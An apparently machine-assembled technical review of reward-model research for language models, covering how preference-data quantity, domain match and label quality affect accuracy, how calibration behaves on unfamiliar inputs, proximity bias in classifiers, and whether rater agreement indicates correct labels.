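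The finished 8-billion-parameter model matched chatbot users' choices 77.3% of the time and picked the verified answer 83.4% of the time. An earlier model of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 62.2% and 62.5%. Accuracy on users' preferences can therefore improve with more data, even though the forum votes in *WorldPM* did little for it. The difference is probably because Liu and colleagues used human-checked examples to guide the labelling, while forum votes reflect a different community's standards. Both the number of pairs and the quality of the labels changed, so the gain can't be attributed to quantity alone.

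### Data that resembles the test

The size of a training set is a poor guide to how much data lies near the pairs that a reward model will have to judge. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 new comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained one reward model on these and another on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project, starting both from the same 13-billion-parameter language model. Each model was more accurate on test pairs from its own source. On held-out pairs from the new collection, the model trained on the small dataset scored 73.4% and the other 68.6%. On the older project's test set, they scored 61.9% and 69.3% respectively.

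The second gap is much more certain than the first, because its standard errors are 0.2 points, compared with about two points in the new collection. On another 200 pairs from the new collection, the two models scored almost the same, at 69.5% and 69.0%.

The two datasets cover almost the same topics. Scheurer and colleagues took their posts from the same Reddit collection, so the 90,000 comparisons densely covered prompts like theirs. However, different language models wrote the summaries, and different people compared them. Each reward model's advantage on its own test set could come from training on similar summaries or from learning the habits of the people who rated its training data, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

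Accuracy still rose with the amount of data within the new collection, from 53.4% with 100 comparisons to 67.2% with 1,000 and 73.4% with 5,000. Between 1,000 and 5,000, it rose nearly three points per doubling, more than twice the rate that Stiennon and colleagues found in their larger dataset. Additional data seems to improve accuracy most when data is scarce.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a broader version of this test. They trained reward models on three datasets: choices by users of the Chatbot Arena website, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Across three base models, accuracy averaged 77% on held-out pairs from the training dataset and 66% on other datasets. Some of that gap may arise because the other test sets are harder. The results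 for their smallest model allow a fairer comparison, since each column below uses the same test pairs:

| Training data | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (22,000 pairs) | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF (115,000) | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback (340,000) | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the model trained on matching data led by more than 11 points. On Arena, the UltraFeedback model did as well as the one trained on Arena data. The UltraFeedback model had about fifteen times as many training pairs, from a different labeller. A large enough outside dataset can apparently sometimes make up for a poor match.

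Pukdee and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a reward model on each sample, fitting only a final scoring layer on the same frozen language model. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and responses. They also calculated each training set's connectivity to that test, which measures how well the training comparisons link the responses to be ranked.

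| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, both of which emphasise safety, gave the two lowest accuracies. Otherwise, accuracy didn't rise with connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but gave no lower accuracy, and SHP has the highest connectivity but came almost four points behind UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its wider margins, but UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test used prompts and responses similar to its own. Four datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

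The test labels are another weakness, because they came from a different reward model, the 8-billion-parameter one that Liu and colleagues built. That model was trained on public preference datasets and chose the wrong response in about one in six pairs with verified answers. The accuracies in the table therefore measure agreement with a fallible model.

Some reward models also do well on topics that their preference data does not cover. Wang and colleagues trained one model only on StackExchange's mathematics board. It matched chatbot users' choices on 62.9% of pairs, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on StackExchange as a whole. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model only on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters matched one another (66.9%).

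These models had no preference data on the test's topic. They may have had plenty in the relevant direction, if the qualities that separate good mathematical answers from bad ones also matter in other topics. The language model's earlier training on ordinary text may account for the rest of their accuracy. Either way, counting preference pairs by topic would have predicted that accuracy poorly.

### Common and rare cases within one model

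Wang and colleagues come close to directly comparing a single reward model's accuracy in dense and sparse regions of its training data. They divided held-out forum pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer answer, which was the more common outcome. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won and on 57% of the others. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

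The two groups of pairs are not different regions, so this result does not show that accuracy is higher where data is dense. Every pair has a longer and a shorter answer, and only the label shows which group the pair belongs to. A model that always chose the longer answer would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second. The early model had mostly learned which outcome was common, and with more data it learned when to predict the other one.

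RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark, offers another natural comparison because it uses prompts that reward models should not have seen in training. Liu and colleagues' earlier 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on the original RewardBench and 71.8% on the new one. But scores would probably have fallen even with familiar prompts, because RewardBench 2 is also harder in other ways. The model must find the best of several responses instead of the better of two, and some of the responses are very similar.

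Differences in accuracy between languages or dialects are equally hard to interpret. If a language has few preference pairs, the underlying language model was usually pretrained on less text in that language too. The test questions may be translations, and the raters may come from a smaller pool. Any of these could lower accuracy, and adding preference pairs would not necessarily raise it.

The difficulty of a comparison can even affect accuracy more than the density of similar training data. Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that the wrong person did what the post described. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original summary 97.2% of the time. Such reversals were probably rare in the training comparisons, but they are obvious errors, and the model detected them far more reliably than it predicted raters' choices between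 ordinary news summaries.

### Density and its companions

Label quality also varies between regions. Wang and colleagues trained models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested them on questions with verified answers. The model trained on StackExchange scored 62.1%, against 59.4% for Reddit and 57.7% for Quora. The number of pairs was the same, so the difference must come from the content or the votes. Density will look more helpful than it is if careful raters work on the most common tasks, and less helpful if those tasks are labeled in a hurry.

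Errors in the test labels can also distort measured accuracy. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers 49 everyday scenarios and uses labels from GPT-4. In a sample check, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, matched GPT-4 on 81.8% of the helpfulness pairs. Even if the human annotators were always right and the sample was typical, the model's true accuracy on these pairs could be anywhere from 57% to 94%, depending on whether it disagreed with GPT-4's correct labels or its wrong ones.

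Tests with verified answers avoid this problem and provide the best evidence that more data improves correctness. On these tests, accuracy rose substantially in Liu and colleagues' project, and the largest *WorldPM* model improved as its data grew. But both projects increased the data as a whole and did not measure how much of it lay near each test question, so neither shows that the gains were largest where the data was densest.

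Liu and colleagues tried to make their training data denser where their reward model was weak. Whenever the model misranked a human-checked pair, they looked for up to eight similar unchecked pairs, had language models label them, and added them to the training set. They added fewer when the model ranked a pair correctly but with little confidence. In their breakdown of the results, a related step, showing the labelling models similar human-labelled examples, was worth 0.9 points. The breakdown doesn't separate out the benefit of training on more pairs near the errors.

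None of these studies varies only the density of human-labelled data and scores the resulting reward model against reference labels. The simulations come closest. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and used the same gold model to label them and to judge correctness. In their connectivity simulation, Pukdee and colleagues fixed the true scores and changed only how they sampled the comparisons. In both simulations, the labels come from the same standard used to judge the reward model, so they cannot contain an error shared by raters. The results are good evidence that a reward model learns the standard behind its labels better when comparisons are more plentiful and better connected, but with human raters that standard may itself be wrong.

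## Is a reward model's confidence more reliable near its training data?

Lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs does less harm if a reward model's confidence also drops, because developers can ignore or recheck pairs with close scores. The harm comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. The only study cited here that tested a reward model at graded distances from its training data found the worst overconfidence just outside that data, so developers can't assume that a confident score becomes steadily less trustworthy with distance.

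### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests how a reward model's accuracy and calibration change as inputs move away from its training data. This is early work on one small reward model, which the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large. The reward model's training data included Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, so English posts and summaries from that dataset counted as familiar. For unfamiliar inputs, LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the posts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, German and Spanish. The translated rows are averages over the three languages.

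| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses made both measures worse. Translating only the prompts cost two points of accuracy but improved calibration.

A rough estimate of the model's average confidence suggests why. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 87% on English text, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Translating the prompts would then have lowered confidence more than accuracy, while translating the responses lowered accuracy by nearly seven points and confidence by only one. Even the 87% on familiar English text looks far too high,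 since the researchers who collected the data agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs.

Translation tests only one distance from the training data. To test several, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced each word of the English text with a set probability, and repeated every experiment with ten sets of random changes. One sentence, which asked whether a relationship could be fixed, was still readable at 25% despite three strange words, but was nonsense at 75%.

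Accuracy fell as the responses became more scrambled. Confidence fell more slowly at first, so the model was most overconfident on lightly scrambled responses. With heavier scrambling, confidence dropped quickly and closed the gap with accuracy. Calibration on the most scrambled responses was excellent, better than on untouched text. Results for the translated summaries were much like those for summaries scrambled at about 15%, where the model was overconfident.

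Good calibration on unreadable text is little evidence of a good reward model. When both summaries are unreadable, there may no longer be a better one, and LeVine and colleagues warn that the original labels may not hold for heavily scrambled text. If the labels become random, any model's accuracy approaches 50%, so a model that gives the two summaries nearly equal scores will be well calibrated even if it can't tell them apart.

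Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected, which suggests that this model scored summaries largely independently of the post. If so, the density of training data near a prompt would be of little use for predicting how reliable the model's scores are.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, since developers don't always release the training data needed to measure distance. They used the energy score, which comes from work on image classifiers:

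$$E = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

The energy is high when both responses score low. A randomly chosen pair with translated responses had a higher energy than a randomly chosen English pair 73% of the time, compared with 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. Guessing would give 50%. In theory, we should not expect much more, because adding a constant to both scores changes the energy but not the Bradley–Terry loss, so that loss alone does not train the model to score unfamiliar text low.

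### Familiar and unfamiliar mathematics

A more recent comparison, *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), examines process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of a finished response. The paper interprets each score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step would reach the correct answer. It estimates the true probability by generating many continuations and counting the correct ones, so calibration is measured against verified answers instead of raters' choices.

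Researchers tested reward models on MATH500, which they treated as familiar to the reward models, and on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American competition. Six language models wrote the solutions. The main reward model's calibration error ranged from 10% to 28% on MATH500 and from 24% to 51% on AIME. It was larger on AIME for five of the six language models, and most of the error was overconfidence.

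That fits the density assumption better than the scrambled summaries do, but AIME problems are also much harder. The language model R1-Qwen-7B solved 76% of MATH500 problems and 14% of AIME problems on a single attempt. A scorer that gave every partial solution a 65% chance of success would be about 11 points off on MATH500 and 51 points off on AIME. Park and colleagues measured almost exactly those errors for that model. The real scores did vary, but a drop in success rates can produce a large calibration error without any effect of distance.

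Park and colleagues then retrained the reward model's final layer on solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. Its error on AIME fell below 10% for all six language models, and for five of them it was now lower than on MATH500. The AIME error was low partly because low success rates are easy to predict. The weakest language model solved fewer than 1% of AIME problems per attempt, so an estimate near zero is almost always close. When Park and colleagues weighted every confidence bin equally, regardless of how many predictions it held, the error was still larger on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six models. Whether calibration is worse on the unfamiliar problems therefore depends on how one averages the error.

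### Proximity bias in classifiers

Neither study compares dense with sparse regions inside the training distribution. The best evidence on that comes from image classifiers, which are trained to assign photographs to a fixed set of categories, whereas reward models are trained to predict which of two responses someone prefers. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 publicly available classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image they computed its proximity, $e^{-d_{10}(z)}$, where $z$ is the image's embedding from the classifier's next-to-last layer and $d_{10}(z)$ is the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Proximity is close to 1 in dense regions and close to 0 in sparse ones. They took the neighbours from held-out images instead of the training set, because held-out images are readily available when one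 adjusts a classifier's confidence.

Classifiers are usually both more accurate and more confident in dense regions, so comparing accuracy alone would not show whether their confidence is equally reliable in sparse ones. Xiong and colleagues therefore compared images with the same confidence. They divided the images into five equal groups by proximity, drew 10,000 from the densest group, and matched each with an image from the sparsest group on which the classifier was about equally confident. They then repeated the matching in the other direction. The bias index is the accuracy on the dense images minus the accuracy on the sparse ones. An index of 0.05 would mean that, at the same confidence, the classifier is five percentage points more accurate in dense regions.

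Most of the classifiers had a positive index, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call proximity bias. The difference was statistically significant for more than 80% of them, and for 72% after a correction for multiple tests. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, tended to show more of this bias than older convolutional networks. Overfitting may be one cause, because accuracy was 32 points lower on held-out images than on training images in sparse regions, but only 0.6 points lower in dense ones.

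Expected calibration error, the standard measure, can be zero even when a model is underconfident in dense regions and overconfident in sparse ones. In Xiong and colleagues' example, a classifier is 70% confident about every image, but it is right about 90% of the images in a dense region and 50% of those in an equally large sparse region. Its overall accuracy is 70%, the same as its confidence, so its expected calibration error is zero. Their alternative measure, which groups predictions by proximity as well as confidence, gives 0.20, matching the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy in each region.

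Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number. It barely changed the bias index, as expected, because lowering confidence everywhere helps in the sparse region but hurts in the dense one. Xiong and colleagues' method, which adjusts confidence according to proximity, removed most of the bias.

They found a similar effect in text. After temperature scaling, a language model that sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic had a calibration error of 0.5% by the standard measure and 2.2% by the one that includes proximity. Some of that difference is noise, because the second measure uses ten times as many bins, each with fewer examples. But adjusting for proximity lowered the second figure to 1.3%, so at least part of the difference was real.

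A reward model could well have the same bias, since it is usually a transformer with a new final layer. But the comparison is loose, because proximity measures density by distance, so it would miss a difference like the wrong button in the router example.

### Local calibration

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, ask for more than equal treatment of dense and sparse regions. They want a classifier's probabilities to be right in the neighbourhood of each individual input. For an input $x_i$, they average the labels $y_j$ of other inputs, giving nearer ones more weight through a function $k_\gamma$:

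$$\hat\theta(x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j} k_\gamma(x_i, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_{j} k_\gamma(x_i, x_j)}, \qquad \lVert \hat p(x_i) - \hat\theta(x_i) \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

The classifier is locally calibrated if its predicted probabilities $\hat p$ stay within $\varepsilon$ of this local average everywhere. Barbera and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, local calibration also limits proximity bias. Among inputs with the same predicted probabilities, class frequencies in dense and sparse regions then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

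The choice of neighbourhood is a weak point in measuring local calibration. A small neighbourhood contains few labels, so the average is noisy, and a large one mixes inputs that may have little in common. Local calibration is therefore hardest to check in sparse regions.

Barbera and colleagues also show why correcting for density alone can fail. In their example, a classifier gives a 60% probability to two groups of inputs in equally dense regions, but the true frequencies are 55% for one group and 65% for the other. A correction that uses only confidence and density cannot distinguish the groups, so it leaves both at 60%.

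An extra network can be trained to bring an existing classifier's predictions closer to the local label frequencies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, this reduced the average local error by about 36% and the largest by about 64%. An older method still had a lower overall calibration error on two of the three image datasets tested, so a classifier can have the best overall calibration without the best local calibration.

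For a reward model, the neighbouring labels would normally be raters' choices. Local calibration would then bring the model's confidence closer to raters' choices on similar pairs, even where most raters are wrong.

### Recent calibration results for reward models

Recent reward models can be well calibrated on standard benchmarks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained theirs on about 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, without having raters compare responses. A language model judged how satisfied users were from what they wrote next, on levels from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward model learned to predict the level.

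They tested calibration on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a set of response pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. WildReward's calibration error was 2.8%, against 8.8% for an earlier reward model, ArmoRM. The figure describes the scores after Platt scaling, which converts a score gap into a probability:

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$$

Peng and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the benchmark and measured the error on the other half. The low error therefore shows that the score gaps can be used to estimate accuracy when labelled examples of the same kind are available, but not that the same $a$ and $b$ would work on other kinds of input.

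The gaps also helped select the pairs that WildReward was more likely to judge correctly. It was right on 77% to 78% of all pairs, depending on the model's size, and on 87% of the pairs with the widest gaps, which made up roughly half the total. It was therefore right on fewer than 70% of the rest, which developers could pass to a stronger model or a human expert.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each score from 1 to 9. The researchers measured calibration on RewardBench by grouping the scores into bad, normal and good, and comparing them with labels checked by GPT-4o and people. The calibration error was 26.7% for the underlying language model, 10.6% after training on preference pairs and 5.2% when the training also used labels for the three groups. Part of the last improvement probably comes from training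 the model on the same three-group task used in the test.

None of the reward-model studies cited here reports how calibration varies with the density of the training data. The usual measure, as *RewardUQ* defines it, groups pairs only by predicted probability. Overconfidence in sparse regions and underconfidence in dense ones can therefore cancel out, as in Xiong and colleagues' example. A model with a calibration error of 2.8% across a whole benchmark could still have much larger errors in parts of it.

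### Calibration to raters and to the truth

Measuring calibration at different data densities would not settle whether a reward model's confidence should be read as a prediction of what raters prefer or as a judgment of which response is better. If 60% of raters prefer the worse of two responses, a model that gives that response a 60% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated to the raters. Read as a judgment of quality, the same output is 60% confidence that the worse response is better.

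When most raters make the same mistake, more data makes a reward model more confident in that mistake. Suppose that in some common type of comparison, 80% of raters prefer the worse response. A model trained on few of these comparisons might give the worse response a 55% chance of winning, while a model trained on many would give it 80%.

| Training data | Model's confidence | Calibration error against raters | Calibration error against the truth |
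|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 55% | 25% | 55% |
| Dense | 80% | 0% | 80% |

As the data accumulates, the model's calibration becomes perfect when measured against raters' labels, but its calibration against reference labels starts out poor and gets worse, because it picks the wrong response every time with increasing confidence.

Random rater error instead makes a reward model underconfident. If 70% of raters pick the better response on every pair, a model that has learned the raters' probabilities is always right but only 70% confident. Its confidence is 30 percentage points too low. This is harmless when developers only need a ranking, but otherwise it may lead them to pay for unnecessary checks.

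The two kinds of error can also cancel out. Suppose that raters split 70 to 30 on every pair, and that the majority is right on 70% of the pairs. A model that has learned the raters' probabilities is 70% confident about every pair and right about 70% of them, so its calibration error is zero against both the raters and the truth. Yet its confidence is 30 points too low where the majority is right and 70 points too high where the majority is wrong. If the training data is equally dense around both kinds of pair, sorting pairs by density would not separate them. Platt scaling would not separate them either, because it gives the same confidence to every pair with the same score gap.

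Peng and colleagues found a real case of feedback that is wrong in a consistent direction. Users often reacted negatively when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. The researchers used a language model to find such reactions and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. On the benchmark's pairs about dangerous requests, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the correct refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, it scored 97.0% without the corrections and 72.0% with them. The uncorrected model had learned to prefer an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request, which roughly matched the users' reactions. Testing it on held-out reactions from the same users would therefore have given little sign of the problem.

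## Does agreement among raters show that their labels are right?

Reference labels are expensive, so developers usually judge preference data by how often raters agree. High agreement is good evidence of correct labels when raters do better than chance and err independently. When raters share a mistake, they agree on the wrong label, so high agreement is poor evidence that the labels are correct.

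### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each sort 100 responses into harmful and safe, and each calls ten of them harmful. They agree that four are harmful and 84 are safe, so their raw agreement is 88%. But two people who each picked ten responses at random would agree on about 82, since $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

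$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If the two labels were equally common, as "first response better" and "second response better" usually are, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' harms to disabled people, pairs of raters gave the same verdict, harmful or safe, on 382 of 525 responses (73%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.31.

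When raters use a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. Many researchers consider data reliable if it scores at least 0.8 on such measures.

### Agreement rates in preference data

Published agreement rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a public dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two rated responses each, where weighted kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the project collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and had reviewers check the work.

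*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual ratings, including those for pairs that the developers had discarded, to determine which response each rater preferred. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for agreement between raters, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher kappa, 0.890, for more than 40,000 pairs. The researchers recruited specialists for technical subjects, which may have raised agreement. But they also kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed too much. This kind of selection can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three must make the same choice, so the three closest ratings always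 agree perfectly. A finer scale reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Agreement on subjective tasks is still low in recent unfiltered data. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. Raters also don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

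### Agreement and the ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement among raters limits how well any reward model can predict held-out labels, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree. If a share $m$ of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair, two raters agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. A model that always picks the more popular response matches a random rater with probability $m$, which is never lower. With $m = 0.8$, two raters agree 68% of the time and the model matches a rater 80% of the time.

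The highest rate at which a model could match raters' individual choices depends on how their disagreement is spread across pairs. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they always agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the others, no model could match their individual choices more than 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, the limit would be 84%.

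A model can agree even more often with a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's choice. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model agreed with the majority about which argument was more persuasive 72% of the time, although two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

*UrbanAlign* (2026) tests a model that predicts which of two street photographs people think looks safer. The model was right 81.8% of the time, and two random halves of the voters agreed 81.6% of the time. The paper infers from this that the task is solved. But because each half's votes are noisy, a model that always predicted the popular choice would match each half more often than the halves match each other, so there may be room to improve.

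Differences between reward models tested on the same labels are easier to interpret. *DualEval* (2026) compares two such models on pairs where people had picked a clear winner. On 195 coding pairs, one was right 74% of the time and the other 57%, a gap that can't come from disagreement among raters. Both did better on mathematics, at 88% and 71%. Part of that improvement could be because people's choices are more predictable in mathematics, but we can't tell how much from one label per pair.

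A model can also be more correct than the people it learns from. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements and compared both with independent diagnoses. Almost every model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Each model applied its clinician's usual rule without the clinician's lapses, but it would have applied a wrong rule just as consistently.

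### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures what it should. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that the field too often accepts agreement as proof of validity. Its evidence is a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. Raters can agree because they misread a concept in the same way, share a false assumption or follow the same ambiguous instruction.

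Suppose three raters make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time. Three other raters all believe that antibiotics cure colds, which leads all three to choose the wrong response on 30% of the pairs they see. On the other pairs, each is right 95% of the time and makes errors independently.

| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater is right | 80% | 67% |
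| Two raters agree | 68% | 93% |
| Kappa, if chance agreement is 50% | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 69% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the raters with the misconception, whose kappa is comfortably above 0.8.

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated what happens when a model learns from each kind of error. They generated 3,000 items with known labels and corrupted the labels to imitate raters' mistakes. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

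When the simulated raters made random errors, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy, because the test labels contained random errors that the network had not reproduced. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy could be higher than its true accuracy. The level of agreement needed to prevent this inflation depended on how strongly the inputs predicted the true labels. With a very strong relationship, measured accuracy was inflated only when kappa was below about 0.55, but with a weak one it could be inflated even when kappa was above 0.8. Changing the amount of data made little difference.

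Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's on the items where the two disagree. A correlation there reveals a systematic difference between the raters. The test cannot detect cases where both raters make the same mistake, because their labels agree.

Asking raters to repeat their work has a similar limitation. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes combining agreement between raters with each rater's stability over time. Under this scheme, raters who agree with each other but change their own answers may be making systematic errors, while high agreement and high stability suggest good data. But the three raters who believe in antibiotics would probably give the same answers next week, so their labels would count as good.

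Comparing raters' labels with those from a more reliable source is a better test of whether they are right than measuring agreement. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three trained raters scored each response, and all three agreed 81% of the time. On a random sample of 210 responses, their accuracy against scores from a more expert team averaged 91%. If the raters had erred independently at that rate, all three would have agreed about 75% of the time. The agreement and accuracy figures cover different samples, but the higher observed agreement suggests that the raters tended to err on the same items. The experts used the same guidelines, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the guidelines.

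### Raters who contradict themselves

Removing inconsistent raters to improve labels can also change the standard that the labels express. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy. They divided this by the variation among random sets of prompts scored by the same person, so a lower ratio meant a more consistent rater. The less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, scoring 13.2 points lower on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and a rater's average score was −0.65.

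Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points, but their appendix supports a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to add the two together. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half as much.

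Even an 11% change is large for a choice about data cleaning, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. They aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in scores can easily change the majority label. Labels on ordinary prompts would probably flip less often.

It is also unclear whether the consistent raters were better. Prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater's scores should vary somewhat. Someone who gives nearly every prompt about children a score of 100 gets a low ratio and a high average, which could explain part of the correlation. The data contains no reference labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

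A more direct test used three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. At least one of those scores must be badly wrong by any standard of harm.

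### Disagreement without error

Disagreement among raters doesn't always mean that one of them made an error. Zhang and colleagues identified pairs where raters preferred different responses, excluding those where every rater had only a slight preference or none. Such disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples from both datasets by hand and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

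| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining disagreements in MultiPref were about refusals. Classifying the causes required judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59. Still, taste and ambiguity clearly explain much of the disagreement, and for those pairs there may be no single correct label. But when a response contains a factual error, a rater who misses it has usually chosen wrongly.

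The scores of reward models trained on such data don't reliably show which pairs raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores and tested it on held-out pairs. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, and by almost as much, 1.34 points, when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

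Forcing raters to name one winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose between the responses. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The paper opens with the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

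The 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They approved 625 of 963 (65%). If they had approved that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-supported responses. The result therefore doesn't show that the accepted responses represented distinct but valid viewpoints, although participants' written reasons suggest that some did.

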